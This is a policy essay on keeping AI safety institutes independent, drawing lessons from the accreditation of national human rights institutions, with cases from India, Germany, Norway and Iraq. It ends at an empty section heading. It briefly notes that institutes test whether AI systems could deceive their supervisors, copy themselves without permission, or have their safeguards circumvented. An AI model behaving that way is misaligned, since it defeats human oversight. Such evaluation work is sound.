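# How to keep public AI oversight bodies independent: lessons from the accreditation of national human rights institutions

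## What are national human rights institutions, and why compare AI safety institutes with them?

A national human rights institution is a public body that a state creates and funds to monitor and promote human rights there, independently of the government. Some are commissions with many members, and others consist of a single ombudsman with a staff. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), the membership body that accredits them, counted 119 of them in its annual report for 2025. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

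National human rights institutions and AI safety institutes both report on actors more powerful than themselves, and both depend on funding from a government that may dislike what they report. Human rights institutions have had this problem for decades. Since 1999 a committee of their peers, now GANHRI's Sub-Committee on Accreditation, has checked them against a common standard of independence, the Paris Principles. It carried out 66 reviews in four sessions between October 2022 and May 2024, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024), and it publishes its reports. AI safety institutes are three years old and have no such record. People writing the rules for an AI safety institute can look up how similar rules worked for human rights institutions, provided that the two kinds of body are alike in the respects that matter.

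### What a human rights institution does, and why a state pays for it

The London School of Economics (LSE) divides the work of national human rights institutions into protection, promotion and advice. Protection means investigating complaints, monitoring conditions and holding public inquiries. Promotion is mostly public education. Advice covers research for government and parliament and work with the police and security forces. The same institution may therefore investigate a prisoner's complaint and tell parliament that a bill breaches a treaty. In most of this work, it can only make recommendations. The Paris Principles allow, but do not require, states to let their institutions settle individual complaints by binding decision.

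Governments have both principled and practical reasons to fund institutions that may criticise them. Kjærum gives the principled reason in *National Human Rights Institutions Implementing Human Rights*, where he says these bodies hold the state to its responsibilities towards its citizens. He ties their spread to the democratisation that followed the Cold War. The practical reasons include international standing. GANHRI gives institutions A status for full compliance with the Paris Principles and B status for partial compliance, and those with A status have wider rights to take part in UN human rights proceedings. One indicator of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals also measures whether a country has a fully compliant institution.

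Reputation also gives governments a reason to make their national human rights institutions independent. During a UN review of Pakistan's human rights record, 18 countries urged that its national commission function independently. The commission won A status in 2024. Dawn's *World body accredits NCHR as A-status rights institution* (2024) reported the commission's statement, which presented the grade as proof that Pakistan takes such institutions seriously. A government concerned with its reputation has good reason to grant as much independence as the reviewers demand, but little reason to grant more.

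### The Paris Principles

The idea of national human rights institutions dates from the UN's first years. According to the German Institute for Human Rights' *National Human Rights Institutions*, the UN Commission on Human Rights encouraged member states in 1946 to set up information groups or local human rights committees. These were meant to help the new organisation communicate with its members, not to act as watchdogs. A standard came only in October 1991, when participants at a three-day workshop in Paris drew up recommendations on the role, composition and status of national institutions. The Commission adopted the text in 1992, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 20 December 1993 in its resolution *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993).

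The Principles call for as broad a *mandate* as possible, and a constitution or statute must set out both the mandate and the body's composition. They protect *autonomy from government* mainly through tenure. Members must be appointed by an official act for a specific period, because unless members have a stable mandate "there can be no real independence". Government departments may have representatives in the institution, but only as advisers.

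*Pluralism* means that the appointment procedure must bring in the social forces concerned with human rights. The text lists trade unions, lawyers, doctors, journalists, scientists, universities, currents of religious and philosophical thought, and parliament. *Resources* means enough money for the institution to have its own staff and premises, without financial control that might affect its independence. Its *powers* include taking up any question within its remit without asking a higher authority, hearing any person, obtaining any document it needs, and speaking directly to the public.

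The Paris Principles are short and leave much unspecified. They do not set the length of a term of office, the grounds for dismissing a member or a test of adequate funding. The resolution adopting them also recognises each state's right to choose its own framework. The accreditation committee has filled many of the gaps with numbered interpretations called General Observations.

### What an AI safety institute does

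The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the three initial functions of the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. In its evaluations, the institute tests, for instance, whether a system would help an attacker acquire a weapon or break into a computer network, how well the system's safeguards withstand deliberate attack, and whether it could deceive the people supervising it or copy itself without their permission.

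According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe", and has no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily. The paper justifies a public body by the need for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". This means independence from companies, whereas the concern behind the Paris Principles was independence from ministers.

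The US counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It dates from Joe Biden's presidency, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

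Public testing of this kind is still a small part of all AI safety testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but a public institute sees those models only when a company hands them over. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the companies' control when it argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

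### Three meanings of independence, and two ways to lose it

An oversight body can be independent in three senses. It has *legal independence* if a constitution or statute establishes it, fixes its remit and protects its members, so that a minister cannot simply decide to close or redirect it. It has *financial independence* if it gets enough money to do its work and decides how to spend it. It has *independence in conduct* if its staff choose what to examine, follow the evidence, and publish findings even when they are unwelcome to people in power. An outsider can check the first two by reading the law and the budget, but can judge conduct only over time, and mostly when the body has something awkward to report.

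A body can have one kind of independence and lack another. A ministry unit with no statute of its own may publish frank reports for years because successive ministers let it. Britain's AI Security Institute is such a unit. It describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, and it publishes research regularly. It recently found that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, though a minister would have little reason to object to that finding.

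A good law lasts only as long as the political system that upholds it. The accreditation committee recommended A status for Niger's human rights institution and then, within the same reporting period, had to suspend it because the country's new rulers had dissolved all constitutional bodies by an order of 28 July 2023.

*Political interference* is pressure by those in government to change what an oversight body examines, finds or says. For example, a government might bring a baseless prosecution against a human rights commissioner after a critical report. The United Nations' *UN experts raise concern about increasing attacks on National Human Rights Institutions* (2026) warns that unfounded prosecutions affect many institutions, and that tight budgets, bureaucratic obstacles and restrictive laws are widespread. It cites a GANHRI report in which institutions describe their own experiences,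 and those with a grievance may have been the most likely to respond. Their accounts are good evidence that the pressure occurs and takes these forms, but not of how often it occurs.

*Capture* happens when an oversight body is steered towards the interests of those it oversees. Suppose that an AI institute softens a finding because it fears that the company will otherwise stop sending its models. This can happen without the company making a threat or anyone breaking a rule. The British institute relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to give it access to their models. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A refusal is not capture, but it shows that the companies decide which models the institute can test.

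That second refusal fits neither definition neatly. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The testers regained access seventeen days later, after a change of policy that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The US government had shut out a British oversight body just by asking the companies to withhold their models, and a fixed term of office or a protected budget at the British body would not have prevented it.

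### How far the comparison holds

National human rights institutions and AI safety institutes are in similar positions. The state creates and funds both. They can mostly only advise, so their influence depends on whether people believe them. The actors they report on have far more resources and strong reasons to contest an unfavorable report. Whoever controls appointments, the budget and permission to publish can silence either kind of body without disputing its findings.

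A human rights institution watches the government that funds it, which is an obvious conflict of interest, whereas an AI safety institute mainly watches companies. The institute's government is still not neutral, because it uses, buys, promotes and regulates AI. The British institute's founding paper mentions health service trials of AI for detecting breast cancer, and says the institute's safety work is expected to lead to wider adoption of AI in the country.

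In Washington the roles overlap even more. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an administration that dictates which companies may use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that by October the president and technology executives were working together to give AI a new name and a better image. A damaging test result can embarrass such a government almost as much as it embarrasses the company. ABC News reported that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear both interference and capture, and worry that the centre may tone down its findings in deference to the industry.

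The human rights records are therefore a sound guide to one part of the problem, pressure from the government. Governments can put pressure on both kinds of body in the same ways, and the human rights commissions were a hard test because they investigated the governments that funded them. If a rule on tenure or budgets protected a commission that was investigating its own government's police, we can reasonably expect it to help an institute whose government has only an indirect stake in the result.

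The inference is weaker in the other direction. A rule that failed against a government determined to silence a critic might still work where ministers mostly want to know what a model can do. The favourable inference also needs some care, because human rights institutions have had the support of the UN and an international grade, and a rule that held with that support may not hold without it. And where a government treats leadership in AI as a national goal, its stake is more direct.

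The records offer much less evidence about pressure from companies. The Paris Principles never mention companies, so they have no rules on whether staff may go to work for a firm they have tested, or on research partnerships such as the one between the British institute and Google DeepMind.

The two kinds of body also differ in their access to evidence. When officials withhold information, a human rights institution can still hear from victims, witnesses and voluntary organisations, who do not need the government's permission to talk. An unreleased AI model is on the developer's computers, so even a public institute with a sound statute and a brave director cannot test it unless the developer grants access.

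Distance from government is almost entirely an advantage for a human rights institution, but it also has drawbacks for an AI institute. The British paper argues that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Some American observers told ABC News that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be wrong about this president, but a body that has to face some of the world's richest companies may still need a government's backing.

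For these reasons, it is safer to adopt the purpose of a rule in the Paris Principles than its wording. For example, the Principles give government representatives only an advisory role, evidently because the government is the party under scrutiny. If an AI institute copied this rule word for word into its charter, the rule would restrict officials but still allow an employee of an AI company to hold a seat with full voting rights. Applying the rule's purpose would limit the company's employee to an advisory role too.

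## How does an accreditation review reach its verdict?

Most of the evidence on how the Paris Principles work in practice comes from the accreditation committee's reviews. How much weight a grade or criticism deserves therefore depends on who sits on the committee, what they read and how much time they have. It also depends on timing, because an institution can keep its A grade for years after the committee first doubts that it deserves one.

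### The committee and its secretariat

The committee consists of four national human rights institutions with A status. Each of GANHRI's four regional networks (Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe) appoints one member for a renewable three-year term. In mid-2024 the members were the institutions of Croatia, Honduras, New Zealand and South Africa. Members do not judge their own cases, so when South Africa's institution came up for review that spring, Kenya's took its place.

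Only 25 institutions served on the committee between 1999 and 2024, according to the United Nations, which said this was because members pay for their own travel and the committee worked only in English until it came to its final reports. Both conditions favour well-funded institutions with English-speaking staff. The language barrier should now be lower, since a UN Human Rights Council resolution has secured money for translation and interpretation, according to GANHRI's *NHRIs share experiences and insights on accreditation process*.

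The UN human rights office (OHCHR) acts as the committee's secretariat. Its staff summarise every application, add background on human rights in the country concerned, and handle all correspondence between the committee and the institution. They also attend the members' deliberations to make sure the members follow the rules. The four members make the decision, but the staff probably influence it too by summarising the files for busy reviewers.

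Reviewers who run such institutions know how a punitive budget or a vacant post affects the work. They also depend on their own governments, and the colleagues they grade may later grade them. The United Nations report urges members to leave national, regional and political interests out of their deliberations, and tells observers from GANHRI and the regional networks not to argue for a particular grade. It makes the UN office responsible for ensuring that observers follow this rule.

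### From the application to the recommendation

An institution applies to GANHRI's chair. Under GANHRI's statute, it must submit its founding law, an outline of its staff and budget, its latest annual report, and its own account of where it meets the Paris Principles and where it falls short. Institutions with A status go through a review every five years. The file has to arrive months ahead. In early October, NHRCLB's *La Commission nationale des droits de l’homme annonce l’accusé de réception* (2026) announced that the secretariat had confirmed receipt of the Lebanese commission's application for a review in April 2027.

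Outsiders may write in as well. Under GANHRI's guidelines, their submissions should be specific, relevant, reliable and concise. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026), for instance, came from signatories who had already written to the committee about India's commission in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between October 2022 and June 2024 the committee received 97 submissions about 27 institutions, about a third more than in the previous period. It dealt with 53 different institutions in that time, so nobody outside wrote in about roughly half of them. In those cases the committee had to rely on the institution's own account, the UN office's background work and the committee's own questions.

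The committee questions each institution in an interview. *Nepal human rights body set to retain its A global ranking* (The Kathmandu Post, 2025) describes one on 17 March 2025, in which a commissioner and two senior officials of Nepal's commission answered a panel in Geneva with representatives from New Zealand, South Africa, Honduras and Serbia. The committee holds two sessions a year. Since 2023 each session has had an online part and an in-person part, which raised the total meeting time from about 50 hours to 65. The caseload also grew, from 15 institutions a session to 19, so each institution gets just under three and a half hours, including the interview and the deliberation, hardly more than before. In that time the committee can read a statute closely, but it can do much less to find out whether staff softened a report under pressure.

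The members then agree on a recommended grade and a set of comments. Even an institution that gets an A receives advice on what to improve. If the committee recommends anything less than an A, its report separates the failings that led to that recommendation from less serious remarks, as GANHRI (2023) explains in the report on that year's first session. The members must keep the result confidential until the UN office publishes it.

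### General Observations as case law

The committee uses its General Observations, which it last revised in 2018, to assess each institution, much as a court applies earlier interpretations of a statute to a new case.

The individual recommendations form a second layer. GANHRI has collected those issued since 2017 in a searchable database, sorted by the requirements of the Principles and the General Observations. *New NHRI accreditation database now available* calls them the committee's "jurisprudence" and presents the collection as an aid to consistency. An official drafting a law can look up what the committee told other countries about the same clause. The *NHRI Accreditation Database* includes entries up to at least April 2026, when the committee commented on appointments at the Scottish Human Rights Commission.

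The comparison with a court has limits, because the committee writes the interpretations it applies, and a precedent on one point does not fix the grade. The joint submission from Front Line Defenders traces one concern about India's commission, its use of police officers as investigators, through the committee's reviews of 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first review ended in an A, the next two in deferrals and the last in a recommendation for B. Other concerns may have grown in the meantime, but the database is still a more reliable guide to the committee's objections than to its decisions.

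### The possible outcomes

The committee can do more than award an A or a B:

| Outcome | Grounds | What happens to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A status | Full compliance with the Paris Principles | Stands until the next regular review, after five years |
| B status | Partial compliance | An institution that had an A keeps it for a year first |
| No status, or removal | Not even partial compliance | A new applicant gets no grade; an accredited institution has a year to respond |
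| Deferral | Serious concerns that call for more information, a pending reform of the law, or conditions in the country that rule out a review | Any existing grade stays in place |
| Special review | A change in circumstances that puts compliance in doubt | Stays in place during the review, which may end in a recommendation to downgrade |
| Suspension | Exceptional circumstances, such as the dissolution of Niger's institution after the 2023 coup | Stops counting without the year's delay |

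A is by far the most common grade. In the four sessions up to May 2024, the committee recommended A status for 39 institutions and B status for four. It recommended removing the status of two and suspending one, and it found that the Dominican Republic's body did not meet the minimum requirements. A grades are common partly because most of the institutions under review already had one, and partly because the committee can defer a doubtful case instead of grading it.

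Repeated deferrals can delay a decision for years. According to the review history in the United Nations report, the committee deferred Egypt's institution seven times between October 2011 and March 2017 before it reached a decision in May 2018. It also deferred Malawi's seven times. Argentina's ombudsman waited from November 2016 to October 2023. All three received an A. A pending law or a national crisis can be a good reason to wait, but during a long deferral the A on the official list reflects an old judgment, and someone who consults only the list will not notice that.

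A special review is meant to catch problems between regular reviews. The committee could open one only for institutions with A status until March 2023, when a change to GANHRI's statute extended the power to those with B status. An institution cannot challenge the decision to open a special review. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission underwent one in this period and kept its A status.

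### The challenge, the Bureau and the year's grace

An institution has 28 days to challenge a recommendation it disagrees with, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The challenge goes to the Bureau, GANHRI's governing board. The Bureau formally takes the final decision on every accreditation, as the Kathmandu Post reports, but in practice a recommendation becomes final if nobody challenges it. According to GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023), all the recommendations from that autumn's session were final by 29 November, a month after the session closed, except the one on Myanmar's commission, which had lodged a challenge.

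An institution facing a recommended downgrade has another chance to keep its grade after the challenge ends. Article 18.2 of GANHRI's statute requires the committee to give it notice and up to a year to show in writing that it complies with the Principles. The committee then reviews the case again, in a procedure called "alteration of accreditation", and the lower grade can take effect only after that review.

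A recommendation of B does not reliably predict the final grade, because the second review can go either way. The United Nations report gives dated histories of the institutions that held an A in June 2024. For Africa, the Americas, and Asia and the Pacific, these histories contain ten completed cases in which the committee first recommended a B and then reviewed the institution again about a year later. In five of them, the institution kept or regained its A at that second review (Ecuador, Malaysia, Rwanda, and Nepal twice). The other five institutions (Burundi, Honduras, Mauritania, Sri Lanka and Thailand) were downgraded to B and recovered the A only years later. The list leaves out every institution that was downgraded and stayed at B, so the true odds of keeping or regaining an A at the second review are worse than even.

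### What an institution loses with a B

GANHRI's latest published breakdown, the *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024), lists 91 institutions with A status and 27 with B status as of 20 November 2024, 118 in all. In June 2024 the figures were 90 and 28. The total has since risen only to 119.

The grades differ mainly in how much access to the UN they give. An institution with an A may speak under any item on the Human Rights Council's agenda. It speaks directly after its country's government when the Council concludes its regular review of that country's record and when a UN expert presents findings from a visit there. It may also nominate candidates for these expert posts. Within GANHRI, only institutions with an A can vote or serve on the accreditation committee.

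A downgraded institution loses these privileges, and its government loses a credential. The downgrade does not change the institution's statute, budget or powers of investigation under domestic law, because GANHRI has no authority over them.

### India's review, 2011 to 2026

India's National Human Rights Commission has held an A grade since 1999. The committee renewed it in May 2011 but formally raised concerns that year, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI members should sustain pressure for reforms* (2026), a joint letter from ten organisations. At the next regular review, in November 2016, the committee deferred its decision for a year, then renewed the A in November 2017. It has not confirmed the grade since. In March 2023 it deferred the case to 2024, and in 2024 it deferred the case again to 2025.

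In March 2025 the committee recommended downgrading the commission from A to B status, chiefly because it doubted the commission's independence from the government. The downgrade could not take effect before 2026, as ThePrint reported, but The Leaflet's *As India's NHRC gets a downgraded 'B' status, a logical conclusion* stated that GANHRI had officially downgraded the commission on 23 April 2025. The commission still had its A status eighteen months later.

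The panel that questioned Nepal's officials in March 2025 included members from Honduras, Serbia and South Africa, and it recommended that Nepal keep its A status. The same session also dealt with India. Official sources there had dismissed bodies such as GANHRI as "left-leaning Western institutions" while the 2024 decision was pending, a description that fits the committee poorly.

According to a later joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch, the Indian commission challenged the recommendation with the support of the institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. All four had A status, though Rwanda's had faced a recommended downgrade in 2012. The Bureau rejected the challenge in December 2025 and sent the matter back to the committee. India's chairperson is a member of the Bureau, so the commission lost before its chairperson's own colleagues, despite its connections and India's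 size. That counts in favour of the procedure, although one case cannot show how the Bureau usually behaves.

The committee's final decision, due in April 2026, slipped to November, which extended the year's grace to twenty months. In the meantime the chairperson suggested overhauling the Paris Principles and replacing GANHRI as the body that oversees accreditation, which the ten organisations called self-serving. In *India's national human rights institution is failing its responsibilities* (2026), the International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, urged the committee in October to lower the grade. The joint submission that Front Line Defenders published a week later made the same request. It acknowledged that the commission was opening more cases on its own initiative, but called the improvements cosmetic.

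The outcome of the November review was still unclear on 5 December 2026, when two Indian legal news sites reported on a lecture by Ujjal Bhuyan, a judge of India's Supreme Court. *International Downgrading Of NHRC Shows Downslide Of Indian Human Rights Protection Framework* (Shrivastava, 2026) treated the downgrade as a fact. *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) described it as a recommendation, but quoted the judge as saying that GANHRI had accepted it.

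The judge's words do not settle the question. In the passage Joshi quotes, the judge mentioned the March 2025 recommendation but not a decision in November. By "accepted" he may have meant the Bureau's rejection of the challenge a year earlier, which left the recommendation in place but did not put it into effect. He also wrongly described the committee as a UN body, so his account of the procedure is weak evidence of the result.

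A gap of several weeks between a session and its published result is normal. Malaysia's commission, for example, announced its renewed A on 9 June, after that spring's session (SUHAKAM, 2026). India's last recorded grade is an A, which Front Line Defenders and its partners asked the committee to change in October 2026. The reports of the judge's lecture are not enough evidence to replace it with a B.

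## Does an oversight body need its own law?

In the first of its General Observations, the accreditation committee wants human rights institutions to be established by the constitution or parliament, not by the executive. Its reason is that a minister who has created an oversight body by decree can close it, or give it different work, by another decree. To do the same to a body with its own statute, the government must bring a bill to parliament, defend it in public and win a vote.

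### What the committee expects the law to contain

The ICC Sub-Committee on Accreditation's *General Observations*, written when GANHRI was still the International Coordinating Committee (ICC), required a national human rights institution to be established by a constitutional or legal text. They rejected creation by the executive as "not adequate to ensure permanency and independence". This rule was only two sentences long, but the 2018 version is much more detailed. It says the text should specify the institution's role, functions, powers, funding and lines of accountability, as well as how members are appointed and their terms of office. Without that detail, a parliament could pass a one-page law and leave the rest to ministerial regulations, which would return control of the institution to the minister.

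In its comments on Bahrain's institution, GANHRI's committee cites the General Observation that a mandate "must be defined as broadly as possible", and recommends that the institution investigate all violations, including those by soldiers, police and security officers in places of detention. This advice was about how the institution interpreted its existing mandate. The institution had not shown the committee what it was doing about torture and arbitrary detention, and a broader law would not necessarily have changed that.

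The committee has also extended the Paris Principles to private conduct. In one recommendation, GANHRI asked an institution to seek amendments to its law so it could deal with abuses by private individuals and entities. The same comments list unannounced access to public premises, documents and equipment among the powers a mandate should include. The institution could only lobby for these changes, because neither it nor the committee can amend a country's law.

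The Principles already allow an institution to address the public directly. The General Observations add that the law should make the legislature consider the institution's reports, and that the institution should preferably present them there itself instead of sending them through a minister. The committee is more permissive on national security, where a state may limit an institution's mandate if the limit is not unreasonable or arbitrary and the state follows due process. This leaves open who decides whether a limit is reasonable, a question an AI institute would face far more often than a human rights commission does.

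### Germany: an institute without a statute

In 2000 all parliamentary groups in the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved a motion to set up the German Institute for Human Rights (Saitto, 2026). A motion expresses parliament's wishes but is not a law. The institute operated for about fourteen years as a registered association, the legal form German sports clubs use. It had A status for much of that time, so the committee did not always treat its own rule on legal basis as decisive.

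The committee began a review of the institute's status in autumn 2013. In early March 2015 the German Federal Foreign Office (2015) publicly warned that the institute could lose its participation rights at the UN because "the necessary legal basis is blocked". The ministry, itself part of the federal government, called that prospect shameful and said that the government too had to act. The coalition parties then agreed on a draft, which the government proposed on 18 March, according to Liberties' *Draft Law Gives Legal Basis to German Institute for Human Rights*. The Bundestag passed the law that year, and the institute kept its A status.

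The association and its membership continued under the law, and the institute did not become a government agency. The association's internal rules must now provide for a board of trustees and a board of directors. The institute must submit an annual report to the Bundestag on its work and on human rights in Germany, and the Bundestag "shall officially respond to this report", according to the text in the German Institute for Human Rights' *Mandate, tasks and functions*. If a later parliament repealed the law, the institute would lose its official role but would not be dissolved, because the association has its own legal existence.

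The German case is weak evidence that a statute makes an institution more willing to criticize the government. The German Institute for Human Rights had satisfied its accreditation reviewers for years without one, and nothing in the dispute suggests that ministers had been editing its reports. But the institute had no protection when the political support it had in 2000 ran out. Its standing at the UN then depended on negotiations between coalition parties, in which it had no vote.

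### Norway: an institution inside a university

Norway's national institution also started without a statute. In 2001 a royal decree, a formal decision of the government, gave the role to the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights, a research unit in the University of Oslo's law faculty. In November 2011 the accreditation committee told the centre that it intended to recommend B status, and gave it the usual year to respond.

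The threat to the centre's role came from its host university. In its reply to the committee, the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights (2012) quoted the committee's remark that the university intended to end the arrangement by the close of 2012. A university can offer an oversight body a tradition of academic freedom, which a ministry cannot, but it also has teaching and research to look after and may reasonably decide that another body should monitor the state. A university or standards agency that houses an AI institute as a sideline could make a similar decision.

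The Norwegian government published a review of the country's human rights centre, with a chapter on the main elements of a law for a new human rights commission. The centre and the government had hoped to have a replacement before the end of 2012, but this took until 2015. The Norwegian parliament's *Human rights board in place* attributes the centre's B status to its perceived lack of independence.

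Norway's new human rights institution is linked to the Storting, the country's parliament, and has about 26 employees in Oslo and Kautokeino. Under the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *Act relating to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution*, its board submits its annual reports and accounts to parliament and its budget proposals to parliament's presidency, without going through a ministry. It received A status, as the Storting announced in *Human rights institution gains ‘A’ status*, and at the next review GANHRI (2022) recommended that it keep that status.

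Norway's case shows that even a wealthy democracy could not satisfy the committee by giving the job to researchers at a respected university. But Norway changed the legal basis, the host and the governing board at the same time, so we cannot credit the better grade to the statute alone. The grade also does not prove that the new institution has been more outspoken than the old one.

The link to parliament may also work better in Norway than elsewhere. Norwegian governments often lack a majority, so parliament can act as a counterweight. Where the prime minister reliably has a majority, moving an institute from a ministry to parliament adds some publicity and delay, but the same party may control both.

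### Iraq: a minister in charge of an independent commission

Iraq's High Commission for Human Rights had the legal basis that the German and Norwegian bodies lacked. The 2005 constitution lists it among the independent commissions, and it has its own founding law. The committee gave it an A in June 2021, despite objections from civil society groups. Within weeks, parliament suspended the commission's board of commissioners. Shafaq News' *GCIJ* (2021) reported that the Geneva International Centre for Justice, a non-governmental organisation, had warned that the commission might lose its new grade as a result.

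More than four years later the commission still had no board. In September 2023 the Minister of Justice became its head. The committee opened a special review and, in October 2024, recommended a downgrade to B.

In its defence, the commission said that the minister oversaw only its administrative and financial affairs, and that it carried out its mandate independently. This could be true, since many public bodies leave their payroll and accounts to a ministry without taking orders from it. The commission could also point to the report it sent to the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances in 2025, and it said that its monitoring had led to cameras in the investigation areas of places of detention.

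The commission's account of its annual reports undermines that defence. Its founding law left doubt about whether it could issue them without a board, but legal experts advised that it could. GANHRI records that the commission then published its reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023 following this interpretation and the "approval of the Minister of Justice". Approving a report on the human rights situation before publication goes beyond administration, even if the minister makes no changes.

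The prime minister had also appointed a human rights adviser to the commission in November 2024 without following the commission's recruitment rules. The commission replied that the adviser had asked for the post and that the appointment was not solely the prime minister's decision. GANHRI (2025) answered that government officials should not belong to an institution's decision-making bodies or take part in them, and that the commission alone should recruit its staff.

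The committee had already concluded in 2024 that a structure with a minister at its head "does not allow the IHCHR [the commission] to be independent", and its case did not depend on proof that the minister had blocked a particular investigation. Judging the structure is sensible for reviewers who work from documents and a short interview, because interference leaves few traces and employees who know that a minister controls their budget can guess which subjects to avoid. However, the committee may sometimes condemn an arrangement that does no harm.

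There are signs of harm in Iraq. MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025) cites reports that about 90% of the commission's activities had stopped. The group was not a neutral observer, since it had sent the committee critical submissions before each review. The missing board is also as plausible a cause of the stoppage as the minister.

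In October 2025 the committee recommended B status for the second time. The commission challenged the recommendation, so the downgrade was not yet final in December 2025.

### What a statute can prevent

A parliamentary majority that dislikes an oversight body can amend the statute that protects it. Iraq's parliament suspended the board of the country's human rights commission without amending the law, and years later the commission's advisers were still interpreting that law to work out what the remaining staff could do. A constitution is harder to amend, but constitutional status did not save Niger's institution after the 2023 coup.

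A statute does little to protect an oversight body from a government that ignores the law. It gives more protection against a government that obeys the law but wants less criticism, which is much more common. Such a government has to publish a bill before it can change the body's remit, so opponents, journalists and foreign reviewers can object while the body is still working. If the courts are independent, the body can also sue ministers who exceed their powers. A unit inside a ministry lacks these protections. British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute without legislation, and they could change its research programme in the same way.

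Advocates of legislation tend to overlook that a bill opens the body's whole remit to bargaining. An institute with a sympathetic minister might end up with less freedom than it had before, and AI companies would certainly take an interest in the drafting. The German experience suggests legislating early. In 2000 every parliamentary group supported the institute, and a law would probably have been easier to pass then than in 2015, when the coalition had to settle its differences under threat of international embarrassment.

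Some countries could require a special majority to amend the law. In Britain, where no parliament can bind its successors, a more realistic clause would require the minister to publish reasons for any proposed change and let the institute respond before the vote. Iraq's case shows why the law also needs a rule on vacancies. If the leading posts are vacant, the law should put a senior member of the institute's own staff in temporary charge, so that no minister has an excuse to step in.

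### Writing a mandate for a technology that changes

A statute can also define a mandate too narrowly, and correcting that requires a new law. In April 2026, for example, GANHRI examined the definition of human rights in the Scottish Human Rights Commission's founding Act. The Act covers the rights in the European Convention that British law protects, and those in other treaties that the United Kingdom has ratified. This definition can grow without an amendment because each newly ratified treaty adds to it, but the government decides which treaties to ratify and so controls how fast the commission's remit grows.

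An AI law needs a definition that can grow in this way without leaving the government in control. A statute written around chatbots might not cover systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A threshold based on the computing used in training would become outdated once developers could build equally capable systems with less. Defining the mandate by the harm to be prevented would be safer. The main clause might read: "The institute shall examine serious risks to the public from advanced AI systems, whoever develops or uses them, and shall choose its own subjects." The institute could then publish a list of the systems and risks it is studying and revise it each year. Ministers could propose additions to the list but not remove anything from it.

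Companies could fairly object that such a clause lets a public body decide its own reach. The law should therefore separate the power to study from the power to compel. An institute that reads published research, tests systems on the market and comments on its findings does little damage if it exceeds its remit. Forcing a developer to hand over an unreleased model is much more intrusive, so the law should define which developers this power covers, what they must provide and how they can appeal. Parliament should expect to update that definition regularly.

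The words "whoever develops or uses them" matter because governments use AI too. Bahrain's institution had to be reminded that its mandate covered soldiers and police, and an AI institute's staff may be equally reluctant to examine a system their defence ministry has bought. The law should name the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services, so that nobody can claim parliament meant to leave them out.

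### Who decides what to publish, and what to keep secret

An AI institute's law must state outright that the institute alone decides what it publishes and when. The Iraqi commission's founding law was unclear on this, and the minister's approval became part of the process. General rules for civil servants can have a similar effect. In April 2026 GANHRI noted that Rwanda's clearance requirement for all public officials also applied to its human rights commission. The law should also exempt the institute's research and public statements from any such rule.

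The institute should send its main reports directly to parliament, and the German duty to respond is worth copying, preferably with a deadline. Before publication, a company whose system the institute has tested should have a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, to correct errors and point out trade secrets. The institute could then publish without the company's consent. The law should also override any contract that gives a company a veto over publication, because an institute that depends on voluntary access will be tempted to sign such a contract.

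Secrecy is harder to regulate for an AI institute than for a human rights commission. A description of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and the institute itself will often want to withhold it. The law should therefore limit what the institute may disclose, but not what it may examine. If ministers could bar the institute from examining a whole subject on security grounds, nobody outside the government would learn whether there was a problem.

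The committee's standard of reasonableness and due process can be turned into specific steps. A minister who wants to withhold part of a report should have to identify the passage, explain in writing what harm its publication would cause, and set a date for reconsidering the order. Embarrassment to the government and damage to a company's sales should not count as harm. If the institute disagrees, a judge with security clearance should decide within weeks, because a warning about an AI system may be useless once its successor is on sale. The published report should still give the institute's overall conclusion and mark where the minister has removed material.

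## Who should choose the leaders, and who may remove them?

A good statute is little help to an oversight body if a minister can appoint an ally to lead it or dismiss a director who publishes something awkward. The accreditation committee has separate standards for appointing and removing leaders.

### The test for appointments

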